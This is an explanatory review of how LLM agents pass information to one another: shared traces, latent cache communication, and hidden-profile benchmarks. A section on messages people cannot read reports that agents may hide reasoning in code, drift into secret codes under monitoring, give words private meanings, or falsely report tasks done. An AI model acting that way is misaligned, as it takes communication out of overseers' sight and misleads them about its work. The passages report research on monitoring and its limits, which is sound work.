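Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had already argued for passing on the full record. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) gives the example of building a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. A lead agent asks one helper for the moving background with pipes and another for a bird that goes up and down. The first helper misunderstands and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that doesn't match the background or move like the original, and a final agent then has to combine the two.

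Yan argued that copying the user's original request to both helpers would not be enough. In a real product, the request usually emerges over a long conversation, and the lead may have opened files before deciding how to split the work. Any of those details can change what a subtask means. Yan concluded that agents should share full traces, not just individual messages.

Two helpers given the same full traces can still choose different visual styles, because they work at the same time and neither sees what the other is doing. Yan's second principle was that "actions carry implicit decisions", and that conflicting decisions produce bad results. A better handoff cannot prevent this, since the helpers make these decisions after the handoff. In the shop, A might start sending the word "unknown" for a missing date while B writes a client that expects an empty field.

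Yan therefore recommended using a single agent to do the whole job in order, with a separate model to compress the agent's history when it gets too long. He noted that Claude Code, at the time, used helpers mainly to answer questions and never ran them in parallel with the main agent. He supported his argument with examples and Cognition's experience but gave no measurements.

### When more context makes the receiver worse

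In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) report results from 58,000 runs. They paired a cheap model with a stronger one from the same company and switched between them partway through a programming task, keeping the edited files in place. When GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheaper model, handed over to GPT-5.6 Sol, Sol solved 67.5% of the tasks with Luna's full trace and 79.7% without it. In the other direction, Luna solved 81.0% with Sol's trace and 75.4% without it. The Claude models showed the same pattern with smaller differences.

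A weaker model seems to benefit from a stronger model's trace, while a stronger model given a weaker model's trace seems to follow its mistakes. Continuing from a weaker model's trace can also cost more than doing the whole task. Claude Opus 4.7 cost $1.61 per task when it continued from the full trace of the cheaper Haiku 4.5, and $0.72 when it did the whole task itself. Li and colleagues found a similar reversal. When Kimi K3 handed over to the small Qwen model early in a task, Qwen solved 69.9% of tasks with the whole history in its context window and 56.6% with a searchable log.

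A trace can mislead partly because it contains conclusions that the sender later gave up. In *The Delegation Danger Band*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave models questions answerable from the supplied evidence. Some models also received a correct note and up to 32 copies of an outdated one. The accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, fell from 66% with the evidence alone to about 47% with 32 outdated copies. When the outdated note came from an earlier agent's own work, a single copy was enough to do harm. Larger models in the same family compared the two notes and followed the correct one. Without the correct note, even the larger models mostly followed the outdated one.

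Passing on only the useful conclusion raised average accuracy to 94.8%, compared with 73.7% for passing on everything and 71.5% for starting fresh. This is the best case, because the researchers knew which conclusion was out of date, and an agent writing a handoff may not know. In *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the lead agent selected each helper's context, which also did better than passing on everything.

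### A reviewer with a clean context

Ten months after arguing against multi-agent systems, Cognition was using some. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reports that in the arrangements that work, one agent does all the writing while others advise it. Yan still considers agents writing in parallel fragile.

One adviser is a reviewer that reads only the proposed code changes and looks up anything else it needs. It finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes written by Devin, and about 58% of these are severe, such as logic errors or security holes. Cognition found that the reviewer worked best when it shared no context with the writer beforehand, which goes against the earlier advice to share everything. Yan's explanation is that the reviewer has to reason from the code itself, so it can question a choice that came from a mistaken user instruction. Yan also points to the reviewer's short context,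 whereas the writer may have filled its window over hours of work.

Yan gives no figures for a reviewer that did share context, but Song (2026) ran a controlled comparison in *Cross-Context Review*. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts, each with five planted errors. The F1 score combines the share of planted errors the reviewer found with the share of its reports that were right.

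| What the reviewer had | F1 |
|---|---|
| The finished piece only, in a fresh session | 28.6% |
| The finished piece and the original prompt, in a fresh session | 23.8% |
| The full history, one review | 27.1% |
| The full history, second review in the same session | 21.7% |

The fresh reviewer's advantage was statistically reliable only over a second review in the same session, and its advantage over an ordinary self-review remains unproven. In an earlier version, Song reported a clear win over all three alternatives, but two of the three advantages ceased to be significant after Song excluded a run whose records could not be verified. All four reviewers missed more than 70% of the planted errors. Developers still use the design. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes a system at the company GA technologies in which three types of reviewer start without the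 lead's conversation history, and one of them works from the source code alone.

None of this contradicts the data-processing inequality, which bounds how much information is available, not how well a particular model can use it. The full trace holds at least as much information about the bugs as the code does, and an ideal reviewer would lose nothing by receiving it. *PACE* (2026) similarly notes that, when one agent is compared with several, the bound favours the single agent only if both have the same token budget and the single agent's reasoning does not get worse as its context grows. Real models often reason worse as their context grows, so removing the trace can leave the reviewer with less information and still help it find more bugs.

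But a reviewer that hasn't seen the user's instructions may report as a bug something the user asked for. Cognition therefore has the writer, which has seen them, decide which findings to act on. Without that filter, the two agents can get stuck in a loop or start work that nobody requested.

Cognition made the opposite choice for another kind of adviser, a stronger model that a cheaper one doing the writing can consult when it gets stuck. Yan found it best to send the stronger model the whole context with a broad question, such as "what should I do?", because the weaker model might leave out something important if it chose what to send. If the writer has never opened an important file, the adviser should tell it to read the file and ask again, instead of guessing at the contents. The arrangement fell short with Cognition's own SWE-1.5 as the writer, because it was poor at knowing when to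 ask and what to ask. It worked well when both models were among the strongest available.

### What managers and child agents wrongly assume

Devin can also act as a manager, splitting a large job among child agents and coordinating them. Managers tend to give instructions that are too detailed, which Yan attributes to training on small, well-defined pieces of work. This causes problems when the manager doesn't know the code well. For example, it might tell a child to fix a date format by changing a particular function when the format is set somewhere else.

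Managers also write instructions as if their children shared their context. In the shop, a manager that has read about the refunds page might tell B to "avoid the earlier problem", though nothing in B's context window describes that problem.

In the other direction, child agents do not by default tell their manager about discoveries that other agents need. If B finds that some phones will not update until Monday, it finishes the client and reports only that the client is done, so A never learns about the phones. Yan says this is because models have not trained in settings where they had to pass such things on. Cognition had to work on each of these faults separately and was still working on all of them in April 2026.

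## Sending internal model states instead of text

In every handoff described so far, the sender's model turns its work into text, and the receiver's model processes that text from the beginning. Researchers have also tried copying part of one model's internal state into another instead of sending text. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of such methods, calls this latent communication.

### What a model computes before it writes a word

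An LLM looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token of its input. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every vector using the vectors of earlier tokens. The vector that comes out of a layer is called a hidden state. In Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, a hidden state has 2,560 numbers. After the final layer, the model uses the last token's hidden state to assign a probability to each of about 150,000 possible next tokens, and the software picks one.

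At each layer, the model also computes three vectors for every token, called the query, key and value. The value holds information about the token, and the key is used to find that information for later tokens. To process a new token, the model compares that token's query with all the earlier keys and blends the earlier values, weighting each by how well its key matches. Earlier keys and values don't change, so the software stores them in a key-value cache, or KV cache, instead of recomputing them for each new token.

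Picking a token discards information. Suppose agent A is considering whether the refunds page reads the delivery date, and its model gives "yes" a probability of 55% and "no" 45%. A writes "yes", and agent B cannot tell that "no" was almost as likely. A's last hidden state still encodes both probabilities.

### The case against human language

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* that text is a poor way to convey a model's internal state. Many different states can lead to the same sentence, so the state that agent B reconstructs from agent A's sentence will almost always differ from A's own. Over a long exchange these differences add up, until the agents may be pursuing different goals. The paper argues that better prompts cannot remove the problem because models learn to predict the next token of a single text, not to keep track of several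 agents' roles and plans. It calls for new models that exchange vectors and tie each agent's internal state to its role.

The paper's theoretical argument shows that text loses something, but B doesn't need a copy of A's state. It only needs to know that dates are now written year-month-day, which fits in one line of text. The paper also attributes agents' false reports of finished tasks to language, but an agent that wrongly treats its task as done would presumably pass on the same mistake in its hidden states.

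Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, estimate how much a state could hold. They assume that a hidden state of d numbers expresses d independent ideas, each present, absent or negated, which allows 3ᵈ different states. A text of n tokens from a vocabulary of size V can take Vⁿ forms. To have a different text for every state, n must be at least

d × log 3 / log V.

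For Qwen3-4B this comes to about 236 tokens per hidden state. It is an estimate of capacity under a strong assumption, and the receiver may use only a little of that capacity.

If two agents run the same model, A's cache may hold much more information than A's summary, but it holds no more than A's full context, because the other agent could compute the same cache from that context. Sending the cache only saves the work of processing the context again. A cache from a different model can add more, because it also reflects what that model learned in training.

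### Cache-to-Cache: joining two different models

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, connect a model they call the Sharer to another they call the Receiver. Both process the same question, and a small neural network, the fuser, combines their caches:

1. The software matches the two models' tokens, since they may split the same text differently.
2. It pairs their layers from the end, last with last and next-to-last with next-to-last.
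3. For each pair, the fuser converts the two caches into a single addition in the Receiver's format.
4. A gate for each layer determines whether the software adds the result to the Receiver's own cache.
5. The Receiver writes its answer from the combined cache.

Fu and colleagues trained only the fuser, on 500,000 general examples, and left both models unchanged. They then tested four sets of multiple-choice questions with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, as the Receiver. These are the average scores, with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the Sharer except in the last row:

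| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Sharer alone | 41.6% |
| Sharer writes a hint, Receiver answers | 42.6% |
| Cache-to-Cache | 48.0% |
| Cache-to-Cache with a copy of the Receiver as Sharer | 46.4% |

On one of the four sets, the text exchange took 1,596 milliseconds per question, because the Sharer spent 1,312 milliseconds writing its hint. Cache-to-Cache took 445 milliseconds, including 90 to fuse the caches.

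The text in this comparison was weak because the prompt asked the Sharer for one sentence of background knowledge and told it not to answer the question. Most of the gain over the Receiver alone remained even when the Sharer was a copy of the same model, which had no extra knowledge to share. In another test, with Qwen3-4B as the Sharer and a more elaborate fuser, the small Receiver's score on school science questions rose from 41.0% to 81.0%, but Qwen3-4B alone scored 87.5% in about the same time.

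### LatentMAS: agents that share a working memory

In Zou and colleagues' LatentMAS, all agents run on the same model, so their caches already have the same format and need no fuser. An agent first processes its instructions and the question. The software then converts the last hidden state into an input vector and feeds it back into the model instead of picking a token. It repeats this for a set number of steps, and results were best at around 40 to 80. Then it copies the agent's whole cache, layer by layer, in front of the next agent's, and only the last agent writes text.

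The conversion needs no training. A model has one table of vectors for reading tokens, W_in, and another for scoring possible next tokens, W_out. The software computes once

e = hW, where W ≈ W_out⁺ W_in,

and W_out⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, the nearest thing to an inverse that a non-square table has. Leaving the conversion out lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 5.3 points.

The main tests used a chain of four agents: a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver. These are some of the results with Qwen3-14B:

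| Task and measure | One agent | Four agents, text | Four agents, LatentMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics: accuracy | 83.7% | 93.8% | 95.2% |
| School mathematics: output tokens | 1,118 | 3,324 | 644 |
| School mathematics: time (s) | 536 | 3,729 | 1,952 |
| Medical exam questions: accuracy | 64.7% | 80.3% | 80.7% |
| Medical exam questions: output tokens | 1,746 | 3,444 | 1,841 |
| Medical exam questions: time (s) | 1,360 | 4,142 | 1,420 |

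On average across nine benchmarks, the chain improved accuracy by 14.6% over a single agent, but by only 2.8% over the same chain using text. It produced 70.8% fewer output tokens than the text chain and ran four times as fast. A second arrangement, with three specialists and a summarizer, gave similar results. The savings are large and consistent, but the accuracy gains over text are small. On a 30-problem mathematics contest, for example, a gain of 3.4 points was a single problem.

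### Giving an agent the wrong cache

In LatentMAS, the last agent seems to benefit from receiving a well-formed cache, whatever the cache is about. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) tested this by giving the agent a cache from a different question, which should lower its score if it benefits from its predecessor's reasoning about the question. On school mathematics, Qwen3-8B scored 93.68% with either cache. On the medical questions, using another question's cache lowered the score by only 0.4 points, while filling the cache with zeros lowered it by 14.7.

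The result was very different when the sender knew something the receiver did not. The sender saw four made-up names, each with a made-up code word, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. Qwen3-8B answered every question correctly with the right cache and about a quarter with an irrelevant one. It also answered every question correctly when its prompt contained the pairs as text, so the test cannot show that a cache is better than a short message. The fuser that Fu and colleagues released carried no detectable information in this test, though they had designed it for two models that process the same question.

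Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, found that the receiving agent made some use of the message's content on harder mathematics. With LatentMAS, Qwen3-4B scored 15 points higher than an agent that received no message. A message about a different problem accounted for 8.3 of those points, and the right content added the other 6.7. They tested only 60 problems, so these figures are rough.

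Agents in real systems often know different things, as in the shop, where A has learned about the server and B about the phones. Most published tests of latent communication give every agent the same question, so they provide little evidence about such cases.

### Methods from 2026

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, tested receivers that had not seen the question. They trained an adapter, a small network between two models, first to reproduce the cache that the receiver would have computed for itself and then to help the receiver answer. When Qwen3-8B sent competition mathematics problems to Qwen3-4B through the adapter, Qwen3-4B solved 81.6% of them without seeing the question. When it received the question and a text message instead, it solved 63.2%, and the two models needed about five times as much computation. On subjects outside the adapter's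 training, text often did better.

In another test, two agents each processed some documents before anyone asked a question. A third agent then answered using their caches and a few documents of its own. It got 56.0% of answers exactly right, compared with 35.9% for the same model given all the documents as text. The caches contain no information about the documents that isn't in the text, so the advantage probably comes from training the adapter on this kind of question.

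Other researchers have tried to reduce the data and training the method needs. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sends only the last layer's hidden states and fits them to the receiver's input with a formula that requires no training. *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that agents can send only selected parts of the cache and mostly keep their accuracy.

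### What the methods require

These methods need access to a model's internal states. A developer who uses Claude or GPT over the internet normally gets text back and cannot read or replace the cache, so latent communication is practical mainly with open-weight models or a company's own models.

The models also have to be compatible. LatentMAS needs agents whose layers have the same shape, and even that may not be enough. Cheng and colleagues could not get Llama-3.2-3B to use a cache it received, although Zou and colleagues report small gains with that model. Different models usually need a trained adapter for each direction between each pair. Ten models would need 90 adapters, and a new version of any model would probably need new adapters.

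Caches are also large. Qwen3-4B stores 73,728 numbers per token, which at two bytes each makes about 147 megabytes for a thousand tokens, compared with a few kilobytes for the same tokens as text. Inside one data centre this may not matter, but two companies would have to send the caches over the internet, give each other access to their models' internal states, and train an adapter together. Text works between any two models, and the published standards for connecting different companies' agents rely on it.

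### Messages that people cannot read

*What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands* (Scribner, 2026) reports Microsoft president Brad Smith's warning that agents are communicating in their own language, which some call neuralese. *Neuralese in plain English* (Baronchelli, 2026) quotes a principle from Microsoft's safety report: "if humans can't understand it, humans can't oversee it."

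If A passes B a cache in which the refunds page is wrongly marked as safe to change, a developer can see B's broken code but has no message to search for the error. A schema validator has no fields to check. Zeng's test of how a wrong name spreads down a chain of agents would have been much harder if the agents had passed caches, because it depended on reading every message.

To address this, LatentMAS has a debug mode in which each agent also writes out its reasoning as text, which the software shows to the developer but does not pass on to other agents. Zou and colleagues checked 100 school mathematics problems by hand. The text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the final answer was correct, and it contained an error in 18 of the 20 where the answer was wrong. But the model writes the text separately from the same starting point rather than translating the cache, so the text could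 be correct for reasons that played no part in the answer. Writing it also uses many of the tokens that the method saves.

Another reply is to decode the states themselves. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, one that turns a hidden state into a short English description and another that tries to rebuild the state from that description (*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. Such a description can identify the state without explaining what the model will do with it, a criticism made in the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). *Activation Oracles* (2025) instead trains a model to answer questions about another model's states, and tests it on tasks such as recovering a secret word that the other model has learned to hide.

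If decoding a hidden state gives a short description that captures everything important in it, the agents could have sent the description instead. Otherwise, a person who reads the description will miss part of the message. Decoding can still be useful for narrower questions, such as whether a state shows signs of deception. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes earlier work in which a simple detector, trained on hidden states, found harmful reasoning even when the model's output looked harmless.

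Defenders of latent communication can also point out that text is an imperfect record. A model's written reasoning does not always match the computation behind its answer, and models can learn to hide their reasoning in code if training rewards it, as *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) notes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that monitoring might push agents towards secret codes, and Baronchelli adds that agents can give ordinary English words their own meanings. These are good reasons not to rely on text alone, but a person can at least read a text message and compare it with what the agent did next.

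Zhou and colleagues argue against human language but want to keep it for debugging. They leave open how to connect it reliably to agents' internal messages. Whether agents exchange text or caches, the software around them can log every file they change and every tool they call. According to Baronchelli, Microsoft's report also calls for evidence of agents' actions that does not come from the agents themselves, since their words may not match their behaviour.

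## Combining facts that are spread across agents

A log of every message that agents send will still lack any fact that no agent mentioned. In the online shop, only agent A knows about the server's Friday cut-off, and only agent B knows about the phones that update on Monday. Suppose the lead agent asks whether the new date format can go live as planned. All the agents know that the server and client are finished and the tests pass, so if A and B each treat their own fact as a detail and don't mention it, the team will vote to go ahead.

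### What a hidden profile is

Psychologists call a group decision a hidden profile when the facts everyone shares favour a wrong option and the group can find the right one only by pooling its members' private facts. Stasser and Titus introduced the idea in 1985 and found that groups mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

Probability is part of the explanation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of four agents independently mentions any given fact it knows with probability 0.3. A fact that all four know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 0.76, compared with 0.3 for a fact that only one agent knows. The chance that four private facts, one per agent, all come up is 0.3⁴, which is less than 1%.

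Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks*, adapted the idea to LLM agents. Each agent i starts with the shared facts S and its own private facts Uᵢ, so it knows Iᵢ = S ∪ Uᵢ. Let f(X) be the option an agent chooses when it knows the facts X, and let o* be the only correct option. Simplified slightly, a task is a hidden profile if

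f(Iᵢ) ≠ o* for at least one agent i, and f(I₁ ∪ I₂ ∪ … ∪ I_N) = o*.

This condition is weak because one agent that starts out wrong is enough to meet it. Li and colleagues therefore added two filters when they generated tasks automatically. Agents with all the facts had to be right at least 80% of the time, and agents with only their own facts could be right at most 20% of the time.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, use a stricter definition for some of their tasks:

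- The shared facts alone favour one particular wrong option.
- No agent's own facts single out the right option.
- All the facts together single out the right option.
- Without any one of the private facts, they no longer do.

### The evacuation task

In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, four agents play the leaders of a village that has to evacuate. They can go to West City over a bridge, to East Town through a tunnel, or to North Hill by a driveway or walking trails. All four know that most villagers have cars, but elderly people and children may need help walking. They also know that West City has hotels with supplies and that East Town offers shelter and volunteers. North Hill has only a school without much privacy, and a mudslide has blocked its driveway. On these facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice.

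Each agent also has one private fact:

- Agent 1 knows that the river is just below the bridge.
- Agent 2 knows that a dam upstream is about to release water.
- Agent 3 knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- Agent 4 knows that the truck has reported a fire blocking all traffic.

Agent 1's fact alone does not rule out West City, because the bridge is still passable, and neither does agent 2's, because the river might be low. Together, the two facts mean that the bridge will probably flood. Agent 4 has information about a fire but not its location, and agent 3 has the truck's destination but no sign that anything is wrong. Together, these mean that the tunnel is blocked. The only remaining option is to go to North Hill on foot. If any one of the four agents does not share its fact, one of the more attractive towns still seems reachable.

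In an early test with GPT-4.1, no agent chose North Hill before the discussion and only 3.3% did afterwards. Li and colleagues had deliberately included the elderly people and children, expecting concern for them to steer agents away from a place reachable only on foot.

### How often groups find the answer

The full benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks. Some are new scenarios like this one, some come from earlier studies of people, and a model generated the rest. In the standard setup, agents take turns for 15 rounds, writing a sentence or two each time, and then vote. Nobody tells them that their facts differ. The score is the share of agents that choose the right option.

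Fifteen models, mostly from the GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 generations of 2025, averaged 30.1% accuracy after group discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent given all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 67.1% in groups and 98.1% when one agent had all the facts. GPT-5 Nano was no more accurate after discussion than before. Models that reasoned well on their own did not necessarily do well in groups, and the GPT-5 models did not do much better in groups than the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini.

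People also struggled. Li and colleagues recruited 96 people online, put them in groups of four, and paid them a bonus for choosing correctly. Accuracy rose from 12.5% before a 15-minute chat to 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. The participants did only the evacuation tasks, so their 38.5% is not directly comparable with the models' 30.1%.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) covers newer models. Groups of four agents, all running the same Claude model, discussed two options in a scenario such as hiring, investing or buying property, and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, the right option won a majority in about 85% of episodes for groups running Claude Mythos 5, and in 17% to 36% for groups running the other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running the other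 models did worse than a coin toss because the shared facts misled most of them.

Mythos 5's high score suggests that the problem shrinks as models improve. But Anthropic points out that for a group to succeed, the others must believe an agent whose fact contradicts the apparent consensus, and that agent might be wrong or lying. In a related experiment, an agent made decisions from the reports of four scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Making agents more willing to believe a lone dissenter would help with hidden profiles but also make them easier to deceive.

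### Why the groups fail

A group could fail because its agents never mention the important facts or because they cannot combine them. To separate these explanations, Li and colleagues used software to add all of each agent's information to its first message on 18 of the tasks. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%, so both models could reason with the facts once they had them. Adding an agent that summarised the discussion after each round helped less, since it could not supply facts that nobody had mentioned. It raised GPT-4.1 to 24.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 71.3%.

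Several milder remedies raised the scores of GPT-4.1 groups on three tasks, but none matched the 73.3% scored by an agent with all the facts. Groups scored 10.8% after five rounds of discussion and 23.3% after 15, but only 13.3% after 20, perhaps because agents reinforced a wrong consensus. Telling agents that their facts might differ raised the score to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%.

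Discussion improved accuracy by 34.8 points on tasks with three agents but by only 0.6 points with seven, although the tasks were also different. Prompting one agent out of four to disagree raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

The transcripts help explain the differences between models. Agents running the best models noticed when a fact was new to them ("Your point about the dam is new to me") and asked for more. Agents running weaker models tended to agree on a town before anyone had mentioned the dam or the fire. The setup partly explains why they didn't ask, since an agent that assumes everyone has the same facts has no reason to ask.

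### A short discussion protocol

Li and colleagues then tried a short protocol that does not tell agents their facts differ and does not make them reveal everything:

1. In each of two exchange rounds, every agent states one or two facts that matter to the decision and gives one reason why the current favourite might be wrong.
2. In a single decision round, every agent summarises the strongest evidence and says what is still uncertain.
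3. Every agent votes.

Suppose East Town is the favourite in the evacuation task. Agent 4 has to give a reason against it, and the fire is the obvious one. Agent 3 can then see why the truck's route matters. Requesting objections brings out facts the agents would not have thought to ask for.

On the same 18 tasks, with five runs each, three rounds of talk raised accuracy from 3.7% to 80.0% for GPT-4.1, from 17.3% to 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 4.3% to 74.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These gains are large, but an agent in the evacuation task knows only ten short facts and can state up to four of them over two rounds. An agent that has read a hundred files has far more to choose from, and the protocol does little to help it choose.

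### Consilience: deciding what the group should do next

That protocol follows the same steps however the discussion goes. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, instead use software to decide, after each message, whether the group should go on talking, who should speak and what that agent should do. One turn works as follows:

1. Every agent reports how likely it thinks each option is, and the software averages these beliefs.
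2. The software computes six numbers: the group's uncertainty (H), the disagreement between agents (D), how much the last message repeated (R), how much new evidence it added (G), the length of the discussion (C), and a warning (P) for early confidence without much evidence.
3. A controller proposes an action. It can ask an agent to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, give new evidence, or, if it has said little so far, share its most useful facts. Some versions can also call a vote.
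4. The software checks the proposal and replaces it if it is too poor.
5. If the action concerns a disagreement or a challenge, the agent whose beliefs differ most from the average speaks. Otherwise, the agent that has spoken least does.

The discussion ends with a vote, when it meets a stopping rule, or after a maximum number of rounds.

The check in step 4 uses a loss that is lower when the discussion is going better:

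J = α_H·H + α_D·D + α_R·R − α_G·G + α_C·C + α_P·P,

where the α's are fixed weights. The software tries every allowed action on a separate copy of the discussion and computes J for each result. The regret of an action is its J minus the lowest J that any action achieved. Beforehand, the developers run the controller on n practice discussions and record the regret of its proposals. The threshold for each round is the k-th smallest of these, with k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. With 19 practice discussions and α = 0.1, for example, k is 18. If the new discussion resembles the practice ones, the controller's proposal stays within the threshold with probability at least 1 − α.

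This method is called conformal prediction. Its guarantee covers only the loss J at a single step, and the software computes J without knowing the correct answer. A group can therefore take an approved action at every turn and still choose the wrong option.

On HiddenBench, the best version averaged 83% over 12 models, compared with 26% for agents taking turns and about 70% for agents that had all the facts but did not discuss them. Qwen3-0.6B reached 29%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved every task. The best controller was a short list of fixed rules, such as challenging the favourite when confidence is high and recent evidence is weak. Without the statistical check, the same rules averaged 82.4% on these models, so nearly all of the gain seems to come from steering the discussion. The check also takes the most computation, because every action it tries needs a new message and new beliefs from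 every agent. A controller that learned from only five of the tasks averaged 73% on the other 60.

### Silo-Bench: when agents know that the data is split

Agents in HiddenBench don't know that they need one another's facts, but those in *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) do. Each agent receives an equal share of the data for a computing problem and is told that no agent can solve it alone. The 30 tasks come in three levels of ten. In the first, each agent works on its own share and the results are then combined, as when finding the largest number in a list. In the second, each agent mainly needs results from its neighbours, as when computing a running total. In the third, any agent may need data from any other, as when sorting a list.

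The teams had 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 agents, which communicated by direct messages, by broadcasts, or through a shared file system. All agents in a team ran the same open-weight model from 2025: DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B or Qwen3-Next-80B. That makes 54 combinations of size, channel and model, and 1,620 runs over the 30 tasks. The researchers ran each case only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

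They scored each run in two ways. The success score is the share of agents that submit exactly the right answer:

S = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ = y*],

where ŷᵢ is agent i's answer, y* is the right one, and the bracket counts 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The partial-correctness score is

P = (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ,

where qᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how nearly right agent i's answer is. In a sorting task, qᵢ is the length of the longest correctly ordered subsequence divided by the length of the whole list. Suppose four agents have to sort 100 numbers, three get everything right and the fourth gets 90 in order. Then S is 0.75 and P is 0.975.

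The fourth agent must have received almost all the data to get that close, so the gap between P and S suggests that the agent made its mistake while combining the data. Messages probably weren't lost, because the software stores every message and makes it available at the start of the next round. On the easiest tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 had a P of 88.0% and an S of 62.0%. On the hardest tasks with 50 or more agents, no agent submitted a correct answer, but P was 8% to 16%.

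The gap is not conclusive, because an agent that never heard from a few of its teammates can also come close. In the logs of about 300 runs that Liu and colleagues classified, some agent submitted an answer before it had enough data in 37.2% of runs, agents submitted conflicting answers in 29.9%, and an agent that had all the data computed the wrong answer in 28.6%. These categories overlap. In one run with 100 agents, an agent submitted an answer after contacting only 28 others. In another, an agent with complete data answered 619 instead of 620. Only the third category is purely a failure to integrate the data, and in the most common one, an agent misjudged whether it had heard enough.

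These are the average success scores:

| | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct messages | 38.9% | 20.3% | 10.5% |
| Broadcast | 40.4% | 14.4% | 4.5% |
| Shared file system | 31.5% | 16.0% | 9.5% |
| 2 agents | 61.2% | 34.4% | 17.2% |
| 5 agents | 48.5% | 28.0% | 9.1% |
| 10 agents | 39.9% | 14.0% | 8.6% |
| 20 agents | 33.6% | 13.2% | 7.4% |
| 50 agents | 19.0% | 5.2% | 5.1% |
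| 100 agents | 18.1% | 6.4% | 1.3% |

No channel was best for every model. In Liu and colleagues' averages, two of the three models did better with shared files than with broadcasts. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 fits their description of the shared file system as consistently weaker.

Success fell sharply as teams grew, partly because the total amount of data grew with them. A single GPT-OSS-120B agent with all the data solved 96.7% of the easiest tasks at the two-agent size and 20.0% at the 100-agent size, while teams solved 82.0% and 10.0%. Agents in large teams also reached a smaller share of their teammates. DeepSeek-V3.1 agents sent 2.80 messages for every possible pair of sender and recipient in teams of two, but 0.14 in teams of 100. On the hardest tasks, a third of the teams without an informal leader succeeded, but none of the teams with one did, probably because the leader could not handle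 all the data its teammates sent.

### Facts buried in documents

In both benchmarks, agents receive their facts ready to use. In practice, an agent has to find them first. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *TeamGym*, built problems from contracts, company filings, medical papers and program code. For each problem, they looked for a minimal set of facts that together settle the answer, none of which one can leave out. They then compared three conditions for eight models, including GPT-5.5:

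- One agent receives all the facts.
- Each agent receives one fact, and a coordinator questions them and decides.
- Each agent receives a document that contains its fact, and a coordinator again questions them and decides.

In a payroll-tax problem, for example, one agent receives either the statement that a worker called George earned $5,012 or a longer document that mentions it. On average, splitting up the facts lowered the success rate by 22.9 points, and hiding them in documents lowered it by a further 19.9. Park and colleagues used only problems that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once with all the facts, which probably made the success rate in that condition somewhat higher than it would be on a random set of problems.

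Some of the loss came from the coordinator's questions. When one agent had all but one of the facts, it shared only some of them in response to a narrow question. On 59 finance problems with Qwen3 models, letting agents speak in turn beat the coordinator by 17.8 points when each agent had one fact, and by 31.4 points when one agent had nearly all of them. The gap no longer widened when the researchers replaced the coordinator's question with "It is your turn to contribute."

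Very short messages also hurt performance. For GPT-5.5 on two sets of legal problems, raising the limit from 32 to 128 tokens per message increased the success rate from 55.3% to 78.6%. Raising it to 256 tokens did not improve the rate further.

Sharing everything can make a team less accurate, though HiddenBench might suggest that agents should do it. Park and colleagues tested this on 44 tax problems in which some agents had none of the important facts. When those agents received documents anyway, they wrote messages about them, and the team was right 21.2% of the time. The researchers then deleted those agents' messages, left the others unchanged, and had the model decide again. This time it was right 68.9% of the time. The test does not show whether the extra messages did harm because they were misleading or merely because they were long. An agent may also fail to detect that it has nothing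 important to add.

### Training agents to share

Developers can also train models to exchange facts. Chen and colleagues had teams of agents choose the best of four options from a table of ratings, with each agent seeing only part of the table. Because the software knows the whole table, it can compute how much each message helps. It first works out the probability P(y* | Kᵢ) that the correct option y* is best, given what agent i knows, Kᵢ. The team's surprisal is

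Φ = −Σᵢ log₂ P(y* | Kᵢ),

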